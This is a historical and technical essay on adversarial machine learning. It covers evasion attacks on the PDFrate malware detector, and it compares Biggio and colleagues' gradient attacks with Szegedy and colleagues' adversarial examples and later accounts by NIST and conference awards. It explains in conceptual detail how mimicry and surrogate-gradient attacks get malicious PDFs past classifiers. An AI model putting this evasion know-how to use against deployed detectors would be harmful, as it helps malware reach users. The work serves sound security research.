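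Each attack started from the same 100 malicious files, a number kept small to limit the load on PDFrate. Before the attacks, 97 of the files scored 100 per cent. The table shows the median PDFrate score afterwards.

| Attacker's knowledge | Local classifier | Its training files | Mimicry attack | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features (F) | SVM | substitute | 42% | 33–34% |
| Features and classifier (FC) | random forest | substitute | 37% | not applicable |
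| Features and training data (FT) | SVM | PDFrate's own | above 29% | 29% |
| All three (FTC) | random forest | PDFrate's own | 28% | not applicable |

The paper gives some of these medians directly and others only as the ends of a range. In every case except mimicry in scenario F, at least three-quarters of the altered files scored below 50 per cent. With 100 files per attack, the difference between 28 and 29 per cent means little.

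Knowing the type of classifier helped the attacker surprisingly little. In scenario FC, the attacker had the right kind of model but could use it only to choose among mimicry files, and the median was 37 per cent. The attacker in scenario F had the wrong kind of model but could follow its gradient, and did slightly better. A sensible attacker in scenario FC would therefore train an SVM as well, since they could ignore what they knew about the classifier type.

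The gradient attack in scenario F lowered the median score by about two-thirds, which is also odd because its surrogate was so poor. The SVM trained on substitute files classified only 61 per cent of PDFrate's training files correctly, and it classified more than a quarter of the 100 malicious files as harmless before they were altered. One possible reason for the attack's success is the mimicry term, which pulls a file towards harmless examples however bad the surrogate is. Šrndić and Laskov reported no run without the term, so its contribution can't be separated from the gradient's. They also made the scenario slightly easier than its label implies by rescaling the features with averages from PDFrate's own training files, which this attacker was not supposed to have.

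Training data also helped the attacker predict PDFrate's scores. In scenario FC, the mimicry files had a median score of 18 per cent on the attacker's local forest but 37 per cent on PDFrate, so the attacker would have been badly overconfident. With the real training data, the two medians were 29 and 28 per cent, even though the local forest lacked a third of the features.

The attacks lowered most of the malware's scores to below 50 per cent, but a score of around 30 per cent is still unusually high for a harmless file. In Smutz and Stavrou's cross-validation, only 17 of 5,000 harmless files scored above 30 per cent.

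Szegedy and colleagues, working at about the same time, had complete access to the research models they tested. Šrndić and Laskov could not see the trained forest, and could not even be sure that it stayed the same from one experiment to the next, though they thought a change unlikely because they finished within a week. They claimed the first automated attack on a deployed learning-based classifier that used real files and no knowledge of the trained model. (Maiorca and colleagues had already fooled PDFrate on a small scale with reverse mimicry.)

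PDFrate was deployed, but it was not well defended. It was a research service with published documentation. Šrndić and Laskov attacked one of the three models on the site, chosen because its training files were public, and nobody retrained that model periodically. The site also returned an exact percentage, which told an attacker more than a yes or no would have. Šrndić and Laskov acknowledged that these weaknesses made PDFrate an excellent candidate for their study, and that more prominent detectors had features that were unknown or much harder to control.

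### Defences that expect the right attack

From the start, Smutz and Stavrou had considered an attacker who replaces the six most important features of a malicious file with random values typical of harmless ones. This attack raised the forest's error from 0.14 per cent to about 26 per cent, meaning roughly half of the malicious files got through. When they altered 1 per cent of the training data in the same way, the error under attack fell to 1.13 per cent, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary files. They concluded that the detector could resist mimicry even by an attacker who knew the features, the method and the training set.

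All of these tests changed lists of feature values rather than actual PDF files. When Šrndić and Laskov repeated the random-value attack with the ten most important features, it worked well on the feature values but hardly at all on real files. They could control only five of the ten features in a real file, and each change altered other features. The original defence had therefore been tested against an attack that barely worked in practice.

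They then tested the defence against their own mimicry attack, using a local copy of the forest. A forest trained to expect random values detected fewer than 10 per cent of the mimicry files. Training on examples of the mimicry attack restored its resistance. The defence therefore depends on the designer guessing the attack correctly, which they considered unrealistic.

The 2014 paper's main advice was to keep enough of the features secret, but such secrecy is hard to rely on. Šrndić's doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning and Security of Non-Executable Files* (2017), describes a later attack on the phishing filter in Google's Chrome browser that began with no information about the classifier. The attackers recovered most of its scoring rules from the copy on the user's computer, then defeated it by changing fewer than four features per page on average. The 2014 paper also suggested using features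 tied more closely to the malicious behaviour, spreading the classifier's reliance over many features, and combining several classifiers, but tested none of these.

PDFrate's creators later reproduced the attacks and proposed a different defence, which uses the middling scores. If between 25 and 75 per cent of the trees vote "malicious", the detector labels the file "uncertain" and leaves it for closer examination. According to Šrndić, the attacks then succeeded 7 per cent of the time in scenarios F and FC, 10 per cent in FT and 33 per cent in FTC, and most of the remaining files were labelled uncertain. About 1.6 per cent of harmless files were also labelled uncertain. Šrndić expected this share to grow in real use, as new software produces PDF files unlike those in the training data.

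### The error in the 2013 experiment

In their 2013 detector paper, Šrndić and Laskov had called the SVM with an RBF kernel almost immune to evasion and warned that a random forest, though harder to evade than a single decision tree, has the same underlying weakness. The PDFrate study supported the warning but contradicted the claim about the SVM. The gradient attack moved all 100 files far into the region that the surrogate SVMs, which used the same kernel, classified as harmless. Šrndić and Laskov wrote that evasion would very likely have been perfect if PDFrate had used such an SVM, but they did not mention their earlier conclusion or cite the 2013 paper.

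The explicit retraction came later. Šrndić recounts that the researchers found a mistake in the code of the 2013 mimicry test while trying to reproduce it. The program had copied the most harmless-looking malicious file instead of the most harmless-looking harmless one, so the test had disguised malware as other malware, and the SVM had detected it. With the mistake corrected, accuracy fell to 50 per cent, about the same as for the linear SVM. If that figure covers the whole test set, half of which was harmless, nearly every malicious file evaded detection.

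Copying a whole file was enough to evade the kernel classifier, so its apparent robustness did not need to be explained by non-convexity or by the crudeness of the copying. The robustness result, which by Biggio and Roli's account had prompted the gradient attack, came from a programming error, although the attack itself did not depend on that error. Šrndić believed that other researchers would soon have found the mistake if the code had been public.

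## Why the same mathematics was described in two ways

The attack on PDF detectors and the search that made a neural network label photographs as "ostriches" use the same calculation. Each starts from an input that the classifier gets right, computes the input gradient and follows it towards a wrong answer. The choice of algorithm mattered little. Biggio and colleagues used plain gradient descent, but they listed L-BFGS, which Szegedy and colleagues used, among the standard techniques that would also have suited their problem. The two groups differed in what they minimised, what they held fixed and what they counted as success.

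| | Biggio and colleagues | Szegedy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How well does a classifier hold up against an opponent who alters its inputs? | Can a change too small to notice alter a network's label? |
| Objective | The lowest possible score g(x) | The smallest possible change, in L2 |
| Constraint | The change stays within d_max, and keyword counts may only rise | The network gives the chosen label, and pixels stay between black and white |
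| Wrong answer sought | "Legitimate", the only other class | Any chosen label, such as "ostrich" |
| Measure of success | Share of malicious files missed at each budget | Average distortion needed to bring accuracy to zero |
| Vocabulary | Adversary, evasion, attack sample | Perturbation, distortion, adversarial example |

The attack in the security paper pushes an input as far as possible toward the wrong class within a distance limit, while the attack in the deep-learning paper looks for the smallest change that causes misclassification. Whether an attack targets a particular wrong class is a less important difference, because a two-class detector has only one wrong class. When Biggio and Roli described the attack for many classes, they gave one version that targets a chosen class, as the ostrich experiment did, and another that targets whichever wrong class is closest.

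### The same direction, a different stopping point

A detector with two features shows how closely the two problems are related. Suppose its score is

g(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂ − 5,

and a malicious sample starts at x⁰ = (3, 0), where the score is 4. The input gradient is (3, −4) everywhere, and its length is 5. Moving straight against it, in the direction (−0.6, 0.8), lowers the score by 5 for every unit of L2 distance.

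In a minimum-distance attack, the score has to fall by 4, so the attacker moves the sample by 4/5 = 0.8 to (2.52, 0.64), where g = 0. Strictly, the sample has to go very slightly farther, because Biggio and colleagues count a score of exactly zero as malicious. In a maximum-confidence attack with an L2 budget of 2, the attacker moves the sample in the same direction but continues past the boundary to (1.8, 1.6), where g = −6.

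For a linear score, the method of Szegedy and colleagues can produce either of these answers, depending on the value of its constant c. The method minimises c times the length of the change plus a loss, here log(1 + exp(g)), which is small when the detector confidently labels the sample legitimate. With c = 2.5, the best change has a length of 0.8 and puts the sample on the boundary. With c = 0.012, the best change has a length of about 2, which gives the maximum-confidence answer.

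The extra distance helps when the attacker has misjudged the detector or the defender adjusts it. If the defender lowers the threshold to −1, the detector catches the sample at (2.52, 0.64) but not the one at (1.8, 1.6). If the attacker has only a surrogate classifier, whose constant is −5.5 instead of −5, the surrogate's boundary is only 0.7 away. A minimum-distance attack then stops at (2.58, 0.56), where the real detector's score is still 0.5. A maximum-confidence attack on the same surrogate ends at (1.8, 1.6) as before and succeeds.

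Limits on what the attacker can change also alter the direction. If features may only increase, as with keyword counts, the attacker can use only x₂, because raising x₁ would move the point away from the boundary. The distance to the boundary is then 1 instead of 0.8. If the counts must also be whole numbers, one added keyword gives a score of exactly 0, and the attacker needs a second to cross the boundary. The direction also depends on how distance is measured. In L1, the smallest change that reaches the boundary is made entirely in the feature with the largest weight, so even an attacker free to lower x₁ would leave it alone and raise x₂ by 1.

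With a curved boundary, the two attacks can move a sample in different directions from the start. A malicious sample might have a narrow legitimate region 0.5 to its left, where the score dips to −0.1, and a broad one 1.5 to its right, where the score soon falls to −3. The smallest change that evades detection moves the sample left. An attacker who can move it by up to 2 and wants the lowest score should go right, although gradient descent may not reach that region.

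### Working files and unchanged pictures

Biggio and colleagues wrote that the distance should reflect the attacker's effort or the cost of the changes, and their measure did not depend on how the result looked. The keywords their attack changed most often included /Comment and /PageLayout, which an attacker can add by inserting comments or new pages. A victim might notice an odd extra page, but by then the exploit would probably have run. The malware writer needs a file that still works and a score safely below the threshold, and has no reason to make the change any smaller once it is within the allowed distance.

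"Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time" also did not require an altered digit to keep its original appearance. With the mimicry term, the attack turned a 3 into something between a 3 and a 7, which the paper presented as what the word "mimicry" would suggest. A vision researcher would consider that image close to a failed experiment, because if people can't tell whether a digit is a 3 or a 7, a classifier that labels it a 7 has hardly made a mistake.

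Szegedy and colleagues were testing the expectation that a network is reliable within some small radius of a training image. One misclassified image inside that radius is enough to refute this, and the smaller the change, the more convincing the refutation. A large change would not have refuted it, even if the network was confident in its wrong answer. Their finding was therefore that changes too small to see could make the network misclassify an image.

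Small changes also guarantee that the correct label stays the same. A PDF with a working exploit is malicious however many keywords the attacker adds, so a malware researcher can allow large changes and still know the true label. An image researcher usually infers the label of an altered photograph from its closeness to a photograph whose label is known. Goodfellow made this reasoning explicit in 2018, when he called it a common misconception that researchers keep changes small to make them imperceptible. He said they would ideally test every possible input if they could label it.

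The two groups also had different uses for the altered inputs. Biggio and colleagues wanted to help a designer choose between classifiers. Szegedy and colleagues saw the inputs as training data, and compared this with hard-negative mining, in which computer-vision researchers find examples a model gets wrong and retrain it on them. Their small MNIST network improved only when they generated altered examples for the outputs of each layer as well as for the images, and those for the higher layers seemed to help most. The result was only slightly better than they expected from carefully applied dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

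They hoped such training would make networks more accurate on ordinary images, whereas Biggio and colleagues expected security to bring some extra false positives. The expectation of Biggio and colleagues has held up better. According to Goodfellow, most of the strongest defences by 2018 lowered accuracy on unaltered test images. But the hope of better accuracy lasted for some time. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* first gives it as the reason adversarial examples matter even if they almost never occur naturally, then mentions spammers.

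### Grey levels and root-mean-square distortions

Both papers altered MNIST digits but measured the size of the changes differently. Biggio and colleagues allowed a total change of 5,000 grey levels over 784 pixels, while Szegedy and colleagues reported root-mean-square distortions near 0.06 for several of their classifiers. Converting either figure into the other requires knowing how the change is spread over the image.

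With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a total change of 5,000 grey levels is an L1 distance of about 19.6. This gives a root-mean-square distortion of 0.025 if the change is spread evenly over the image and about 0.16 if it is concentrated in about 20 pixels. The same L1 distance can therefore give a distortion well below or well above 0.06. A distortion of 0.06 can correspond to anything from about 740 grey levels, if only three pixels change, to about 12,000, if all pixels change equally.

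The figures also measure different things. The 5,000 grey levels were a limit that the researchers chose, and the label changed well before the attack reached it. The 0.06 was the average of the smallest changes that the other paper's search could find. A proper comparison would require running both attacks on the same classifier and measuring the changes in the same way.

The distances between real digits give a rough scale for judging these changes. Goodfellow looked for the closest pairs of MNIST digits from different classes, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. In L1, the closest pair was a 7 and a 9, at a distance of 19.9, and the security paper allowed changes almost large enough to turn one into the other. In L2, the closest pair was a 4 and a 9, at 2.83. The typical changes to the two-layer networks' images were clearly smaller, at L2 distances of 1.6 to 1.8, but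 the classifier with the heaviest weight decay needed a larger change, about 3.9 on average.

Even so, distance is a poor guide to meaning. Goodfellow also added random noise to an image of a 4, changing each pixel by up to 0.3. The result was still plainly a 4, but its distance from the original was 116 in L1 and 4.8 in L2, much farther than the real 9 was from the real 4. He used the comparison to argue against L2 for images and for limiting the largest change to any single pixel, which prevents an attacker from erasing or drawing a whole stroke.

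### Two kinds of blind spot

Both papers use the term "blind spots", but with different meanings. For Biggio and colleagues, a blind spot is a sparse region that the classifier labels "legitimate". The term excludes sparse regions that the classifier labels malicious, because an attacker can't evade detection there.

Szegedy and colleagues used "pockets" to mean improbable regions right next to ordinary images, where the network may give any wrong label. They called these pockets "dense (much like the rational numbers)", but the analogy can't be exact. Rational numbers come arbitrarily close to every point on the line and take up no length. A network's scores are continuous, so if it confidently mislabels one image, it also mislabels every image within some small distance, and those images fill a volume. The researchers also found in their own measurements that the nearest mislabelled image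 was some distance from the original rather than arbitrarily close.

Both kinds of blind spot are rare in ordinary data, but searching for sparse regions would not detect them equally well. Suppose a defender estimates how common an input is from its distance to known samples, as the mimicry term does. An altered photograph lies so close to the original that the two would receive nearly the same estimate. Penalising sparse regions might stop an attacker from using an empty part of the input space, but it could easily miss an ordinary photograph altered to be classified as an ostrich.

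Deep networks also have the kind of blind spots described in the security paper. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* describes work by Nguyen and others that reversed the question Szegedy and colleagues had asked, looking for images as far as possible from anything recognisable that a network would still label with confidence. Using evolutionary algorithms and gradient ascent, they produced patterns that mean nothing to people but that networks labelled as familiar objects with more than 99 per cent confidence, including white noise labelled as a lion.

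The slides also give an explanation that resembles the one Biggio and colleagues gave for sparse regions. A training set is a finite collection of points with large gaps around each one, so training for accuracy on those points does not reward continuity at small scales. On this view, a network without such continuity is still doing what it was trained to do. The slides support this with the claim that ten million images is far fewer than the number of input dimensions, which is false for a network with about 150,000 input values. But ten million points still leave almost all of such a space empty, so the error doesn't undermine the argument.

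Gaps in the data explain why errors could occur near an image, but not why different networks make the same errors. If training left the gaps unconstrained, two networks should fill them differently, and an image altered to fool one should rarely fool the other. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that the main cause was instead the "linear nature" of neural networks. If they are right, "pockets" is a misleading term. In the two-feature detector above, the inputs wrongly accepted as legitimate fill one whole side of a straight line that passes close to the sample, rather than a small pocket nearby.

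### Is the smallest change the wrong test?

According to Biggio and Roli, the main misconception about evasion attacks is that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. Szegedy and colleagues introduced minimally perturbed examples to study how sensitive networks are, not to assess security. An attacker who can add 50 keywords has no reason to stop at six just because six are enough. A designer who tests only the smallest successful changes is therefore preparing for weaker attacks than most attackers would make.

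An experiment they summarise in the survey supports this. A humanoid robot called iCub used a deep network to turn camera images into features, and an SVM to sort the features into 28 kinds of object, such as cups and bottles of detergent. One version of the SVM rejected any input whose features were far from those of the training images. This worked against small changes, though it also caused some extra errors on unaltered images. With larger changes, the altered image's features became indistinguishable from those of the wrong object, so the SVM could not reject it as unusual, even though the image still looked nothing like that object. A test that used only the smallest changes would have made the defence look much better than it was.

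They also cite Carlini and Wagner, who used high-confidence attacks to break several defences that other researchers had proposed against minimally altered images.

Their statistical argument is less convincing. They say that a security evaluation curve shows how far performance can fall for every change up to a given size, while minimally perturbed examples only give guarantees about an average amount of change. This is true if researchers publish only the average, as Szegedy and colleagues did, but the search itself provides more. An attacker who knows the classifier can fool it within a given size limit exactly when the smallest successful change is within that limit, so the smallest changes for all the samples are enough to draw the whole curve.

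Suppose five samples have minimum distances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.5 and 3.1. A budget of 1 is enough to fool the classifier on three of them, so the error is 60 per cent. The average distance is 1.2. If all five distances were 1.2, the average would be the same but the error at that budget would be zero. The error can therefore be calculated from the list of distances but not from their average.

This equivalence depends on an exact search, a known classifier and a fixed threshold. When the attacker has only a surrogate, or the defender can move the threshold, how far a sample lies beyond the boundary matters, and the smallest change no longer shows how well an attack would work. If the search is inexact, a minimum-distance method may miss a smaller change, and a maximum-confidence method may miss a successful one within the budget. Either failure makes the classifier look more robust than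 it is, so a curve drawn from gradient attacks doesn't guarantee robustness. Goodfellow notes that accuracy measured under attack is usually an upper bound, because a better attack could lower it.

The smallest change has several advantages as a measure of sensitivity. Researchers don't have to choose a budget in advance, and they can compare the result directly with random noise. It also doesn't depend on the scale of the score. Multiplying the toy detector's weights and constant by ten changes the maximum-confidence score from −6 to −60, but the labels and the minimum distance of 0.8 stay the same. Biggio and colleagues avoided this problem in their results by counting missed files instead of comparing scores. The smallest change is also relevant to a suggestion by David Choi at the Carnegie Mellon reading group that, in spaces with very many dimensions, most points may lie close to some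 boundary unless the classifier leaves a very wide margin. Checking this requires the distance from each point to the boundary, which can't be determined from the confidence of an attack.

In 2018 Goodfellow, who helped write the deep-learning paper, called the usual research set-up, in which an attacker may move a clean image only a limited distance, a "toy game" that is useful for basic research but not for most practical purposes. Real attackers can submit any input they like. The criticism applies equally to a maximum-confidence attack within a fixed L2 distance, which allows larger changes than a minimum-distance attack but still keeps the attacker close to an existing image.

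### Aims, beliefs, models and venues

The best-documented explanation for the two descriptions is that the papers had different aims. Each paper states its question at the start, and Biggio and Roli later drew the same contrast between evasion and interpretation, citing a talk in which Goodfellow expressed the same view.

The papers' aims also explain their objectives better than their research communities do, since neither objective was confined to one community. Lowd and Meek, like Dalvi and colleagues, had used minimum-distance attacks on spam filters years earlier, because a spammer loses something with every altered word. By the end of 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues were describing adversarial examples in terms of "worst-case perturbations" that make a model wrong "with high confidence", which is much closer to the security paper's objective.

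The two fields also found different results surprising because they had started with different beliefs about classifiers. Security researchers already knew that a few changed words could fool a linear filter. According to Biggio and Roli, the idea that nonlinear classifiers might be more robust was becoming popular. Security researchers were therefore surprised that a nonlinear classifier could be fooled within a realistic limit on changes to the input, even if those changes weren't tiny.

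Some deep-learning researchers, by contrast, had argued that a network's many layers let it generalise far from its training examples, for instance to the same object seen from a new angle. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that this argument assumes that the network behaves well close to those examples. They found that networks could fail there, and that only a very small change to an input could reveal the failure.

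They contrasted deep networks with smoother kernel methods, although Biggio and colleagues had already fooled an SVM with an RBF kernel. The two claims are compatible because an RBF score can change slowly around a file and still cross the threshold after the attacker has added dozens of keywords. *What are adversarial examples?* records a similar observation from Goodfellow's lecture, that shallow networks built from RBF units resist a quick one-step attack on images but aren't very accurate. Neither result shows how such models would respond to a more persistent attack with a larger budget.

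Opinions about which models mattered probably played a part, although the evidence is thinner. Goodfellow recalls that before about 2013, adversarial examples didn't interest most researchers because mistakes "were the rule, not the exception". This helps to explain why the failure of a successful image classifier attracted attention, but it is one participant's recollection and doesn't directly explain the choice of objective. The wording of "Intriguing properties of neural networks" is better evidence. The paper presents the weakness as one of deep networks, although a linear classifier had proved about as easy to fool. Szegedy and colleagues were presumably most interested in deep networks because one had just won the ImageNet contest, though they don't say so. Biggio and colleagues also thought they were attacking the models that mattered, and called SVMs and neural networks "very popular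 classification algorithms".

The venues explain the difference least, because both papers appeared at machine-learning conferences. Szegedy and colleagues presented theirs at the 2014 International Conference on Learning Representations, where attendees would have been interested in what layers and units encode. But the security paper's venue can't account for its talk of adversaries. It seems more likely that both groups chose venues to suit papers they had already framed, although neither has left an account of that decision.

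The difference in vocabulary didn't last. The paper by Szegedy and colleagues never uses the words "attack" or "attacker". In a later explanation of adversarial examples, the AI company OpenAI says the usual way to "make an attack" is to take a picture of an aeroplane and change it slightly in the direction that makes "cat" more probable. Szegedy reportedly ran almost the same experiment to find out what a network had learned.

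## How papers, surveys, standards and awards have told the origin

In December 2014, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, by Goodfellow and colleagues, began by crediting Szegedy and colleagues with the "intriguing discovery" that several kinds of model, including the best neural networks, misclassify inputs that differ only slightly from ones they classify correctly. The paper does not mention Biggio and colleagues, even though the two fields shared a vocabulary. Goodfellow and Szegedy had both helped write the 2013 deep-learning paper, so this early account of the discovery came from two of the people it credits.

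### Nineteen references

The March 2015 version of the paper has 19 references, none of them to security research. Four cover inputs that fool classifiers or ways to resist them, and the oldest is the paper by Szegedy and colleagues. Most of the others cover network designs, training methods, software and image collections, and one reports measurements from the visual cortex of macaques. The acknowledgements list five people, including Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, for discussions or comments on drafts, and all five worked on deep learning.

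"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" introduced the fast gradient sign method, which changes every input value by the same small amount, ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. It argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, so many tiny changes add up to a large one. This argument made the older work on spam filters more relevant, because those filters were linear. Goodfellow and colleagues complained that people often saw the weakness as a flaw of deep networks, "even though linear classifiers have the same problem". They cited the digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues as evidence that linear classifiers were vulnerable, but Dalvi and colleagues had defeated a linear spam filter in 2004, also by combining the effects of many changes. The citation is partly justified, because a faint pattern of noise is harder to notice than twenty extra words,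 but it leaves out nine years of attacks on linear models.

In one demonstration, Goodfellow and colleagues nearly repeated an experiment from the security paper. They trained a linear model, logistic regression, to tell MNIST 3s from 7s. Its error was 1.6 per cent on ordinary digits and 99 per cent after they changed every pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white. Biggio and colleagues had attacked a linear SVM on the same pair of digits, though they showed only one altered image. Nothing suggests that the later group knew of the earlier experiment.

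The changes in the later experiment were also much larger. Changing all 784 pixels by a quarter of their range adds up to about 50,000 grey levels, ten times the limit in the security paper. The L2 distance is 7, about four times what the search by Szegedy and colleagues needed on average for their two-layer networks. Goodfellow and colleagues justified this by pointing out that nearly all MNIST pixels are ink or blank, so people can still read the altered digits.

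The appendix also overlaps with work by Biggio and colleagues. It deals with "rubbish class" inputs, which belong to none of a classifier's categories. Goodfellow and colleagues gave several classifiers 10,000 images of random noise and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 50 per cent. A maxout network, a type of deep network, made an error on 98 per cent of the images and a linear softmax classifier on 60 per cent. A network of RBF units, which respond only to inputs near a particular point, made no errors. Biggio and colleagues had warned of a similar danger in 2013 and suggested a similar remedy, a boundary fitted tightly around the legitimate samples.

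Goodfellow and colleagues did acknowledge that the rubbish class was an older idea. They wrote that Nguyen and others had "re-popularized" it, although a question mark appears where the citation of the older work should be. They seem to have known the history of pattern recognition better than that of computer security.

The security paper by Biggio and colleagues also contained evidence that would have been useful to Goodfellow and colleagues, who concluded that RBF networks are resistant to adversarial examples. Their shallow RBF network misclassified 55.4 per cent of the digits they altered, but they called it resistant because its average confidence in its mistakes was only 1.2 per cent, compared with 60.6 per cent on ordinary test images. A malware detector, however, has to accept or reject a file, and an attacker benefits as much from a low-confidence acceptance as from a high-confidence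 one. Biggio and colleagues had counted missed malicious files, and by that measure they had already evaded SVMs with an RBF kernel. An SVM is not the same model as an RBF network, and the data were different, but the result was a reason to be cautious about the claim of resistance.

A reader who traced the subject back through these 19 references would have stopped at Szegedy and colleagues, because their paper cites no security work either. This is probably one way the single-origin story spread, though the reference list can't show how many later authors relied on it.

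### How easy the security paper was to find

Machine-learning researchers often learn of new work through arXiv, an online archive where authors can post papers without waiting for a conference. Szegedy and colleagues posted their paper there first, while Biggio and colleagues did not post theirs until August 2017, almost four years after presenting it at a conference. The order of the two discoveries therefore depends on which dates a historian compares.

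| Milestone | Biggio and colleagues | Szegedy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| First publication | September 2013 | December 2013 |
| Conference | September 2013 | April 2014 |
| First account of the method on arXiv | January 2014 | December 2013 |
| The paper itself on arXiv | August 2017 | December 2013 |

The security paper was published three months before the paper by Szegedy and colleagues, and presented at a conference seven months before it. Their arXiv posting dates give the opposite order, with Szegedy and colleagues first by more than three and a half years.

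The January 2014 entry is for *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, a book chapter by six of the 2013 security paper's eight authors and two others. The 2013 paper's arXiv listing notes a text overlap with the chapter. The chapter describes the gradient attack on linear and nonlinear SVMs as "our recent work", cites the 2013 paper and explains how an attacker could use a surrogate classifier. It also covers poisoning and attacks on the privacy of training data, and its code and datasets were released.

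The conference paper's late posting only partly excuses leaving it out, because the chapter was already online when Szegedy and colleagues revised their paper on 19 February 2014. Goodfellow and colleagues posted theirs about eleven months after the chapter.

Deep-learning researchers could still easily have missed it. The chapter's title and abstract mention SVMs, malware, network intrusion and spam, but not neural networks or images. The 2013 paper attacked neural networks, but its abstract doesn't mention them either. The abstract describes a gradient-based method and its use on PDF malware, so someone interested in image recognition would have had little reason to read on.

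The wider field was easier to find. The chapter called it "adversarial machine learning" and listed its recent meetings and publications, including the 2007 NIPS workshop, a 2010 special issue of the journal *Machine Learning*, a workshop at ECML PKDD the same year, and five yearly workshops on artificial intelligence and security from 2008 to 2012. Several of these were part of machine learning's own conferences and journals, so a search for earlier work on "adversarial" learning would have turned up some of them, even if it missed the gradient attack.

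Access to the conference paper is harder to reconstruct. In December 2025 the University of Cagliari's repository held two PDF copies of the paper by Biggio and colleagues, both restricted to the archive's managers, though readers could request a copy. These settings are weak evidence of how available the paper was in 2013, and the authors may well have shared it in other ways.

### Dates and names in later accounts

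Biggio credited both groups in his slides for a later talk. He first raised the possibility that only "old, shallow machine learning" is easy to fool and that deep learning is different. On the next slide, headed "Adversarial School Bus", he cited Szegedy and colleagues and then his own 2013 paper. He presumably chose the bus because an audience can see at once that a network has made an absurd mistake, which would not be visible in a list of keyword counts. The same advantage may have helped the image version of the story spread, even among people who knew the other version.

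The slide dates both papers by their conferences, in 2013 and 2014. Some popular accounts date the security group's gradient attacks to 2012–2013, a range that includes the earlier poisoning paper. This widens the gap, and readers could think that the second group had up to two years to learn from the first.

In 2022, Biggio treated the two names as equivalent by listing "Evasion (a.k.a. adversarial examples)" in a table of attacks on machine learning. The table sorts attacks by what they damage and by whether they alter training data or test data. It classes evasion as an attack on integrity that uses test data, separate from poisoning and from attempts to steal a model or learn what data it was trained on. This places the deep-learning researchers' discovery in a scheme that security researchers had been developing since 2006. The two names are equivalent only under the broader definition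 of an adversarial example, because a malicious PDF with fifty added keywords doesn't fit the original definition.

### The account in NIST's taxonomy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems and ways to counter them. When NIST announced the final version, it described the taxonomy as voluntary guidelines first published in January 2024. One aim of the current edition, NIST (2025), is to give the machine-learning and cybersecurity communities a common terminology, so NIST had good reason to look at both literatures.

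According to NIST, Szegedy and colleagues and Biggio and colleagues "independently discovered" in 2013 how to generate adversarial examples by gradient optimisation. NIST also credits Szegedy and colleagues with coining the term, which is compatible with the claim by Goodfellow, one of those colleagues, to have thought of it. Elsewhere, NIST correctly distinguishes the two groups' objectives.

NIST also traces "early known instances" of evasion to a 1988 paper by Michael Kearns and Ming Li, and then to attacks on spam filters by Dalvi and colleagues and by Lowd and Meek. It dates both spam papers to 2004, but Lowd and Meek published theirs in 2005. The 1988 date is more misleading. Kearns and Li's paper is an early study of an adversary in machine learning, but it examines how well a program can learn when an opponent has corrupted some of its training examples, which is now called poisoning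 rather than evasion.

NIST also makes this mistake in its history of poisoning. It says that the first attacks came from cybersecurity, against software that generated signatures for computer worms (2006) and against spam filters (2008). Those may well be the first practical attacks, but the theory of learning from maliciously altered data is much older.

NIST describes the two 2013 methods as more alike than they were. It says that both groups' "threat models" let the attacker inspect the whole model. But Szegedy and colleagues had no threat model, and Biggio and colleagues also considered a second, more realistic attacker who had only a surrogate model. NIST's summary of Biggio and colleagues' work leaves out this second attacker.

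The omission matters again when NIST discusses transfer. Its example of training a substitute model on the target's outputs is work by Nicolas Papernot and others, although Biggio and colleagues had done this with PDF files in 2013. Papernot's work on deep networks is a reasonable example, but NIST doesn't connect it to the earlier experiment, so a reader could easily conclude that the technique began with deep learning.

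NIST credits the projected gradient descent attack to Aleksander Madry and others. After each gradient step, the attack moves the altered input back within the permitted limits if it has gone outside them. The algorithm in the 2013 security paper already did this. Madry's version used the network's loss and became a standard test for image classifiers.

NIST wrongly credits Goodfellow and colleagues with introducing adversarial training, which teaches a model to classify altered inputs correctly. They wrote that Szegedy and colleagues had already trained a network on a mixture of altered and ordinary images, but that making the altered images took too much computation for large experiments. Goodfellow and colleagues added a way to make them with less computation, so they could generate new ones throughout training. This training reduced a maxout network's error on altered digits from 89.4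 to 17.9 per cent. Smutz and Stavrou had also retrained their PDF detector on altered feature values in 2012, so the general idea was not confined to neural networks.

NIST also judges progress by the goal of the deep-learning work. After naming the two 2013 discoveries, it says that later methods improved on both by finding "even smaller perturbations". Smaller perturbations were an improvement by the standard of Szegedy and colleagues, who had been trying to find them, but not by that of Biggio and colleagues, whose attack sought maximum confidence.

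None of this makes NIST's joint credit wrong, and NIST did not set out to write a history. It says its taxonomy isn't an exhaustive survey, and counts more than 11,354 papers on the subject posted on arXiv between 2021 and July 2024. Authors covering that many papers have to rely on a few standard citations, which can easily omit earlier versions of the same technique.

### What the conferences honoured

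Several machine-learning conferences give "test of time" awards to influential papers they published about a decade earlier. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) gave its *Test of Time Award* (2022) to Biggio, Nelson and Laskov for *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. ICML's award page gives no reasons, but according to AIhub's *#ICML2022 Test of time award announced* (2022), the committee called the paper "one of the earliest and most impactful papers on the theme of poisoning attacks".

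The phrase "one of the earliest" allows for the 2006 and 2008 attacks that NIST lists. The award was for the paper on poisoning training data, so it is not evidence of who discovered gradient-based evasion. In his 2022 slides, Biggio lists the poisoning paper directly above the evasion paper but attaches the award only to the poisoning paper.

One of ICML's two honourable mentions that year went to a deep-learning paper, *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, in which Quoc Le and others at Google and Stanford described a network they had trained on images from YouTube. Szegedy and colleagues had used that network in one of their 2013 experiments.

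Two years later, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR, 2024) named *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Szegedy and colleagues, the runner-up for its first Test of Time award, which considered papers from its 2013 and 2014 meetings. ICLR wrote in the citation that the paper "highlighted the issue" of networks' vulnerability to almost imperceptible changes and that this "helped spawn the area of adversarial attacks". ICLR did not say there that Szegedy and colleagues were first, or mention Biggio and colleagues or any earlier attack on a classifier.

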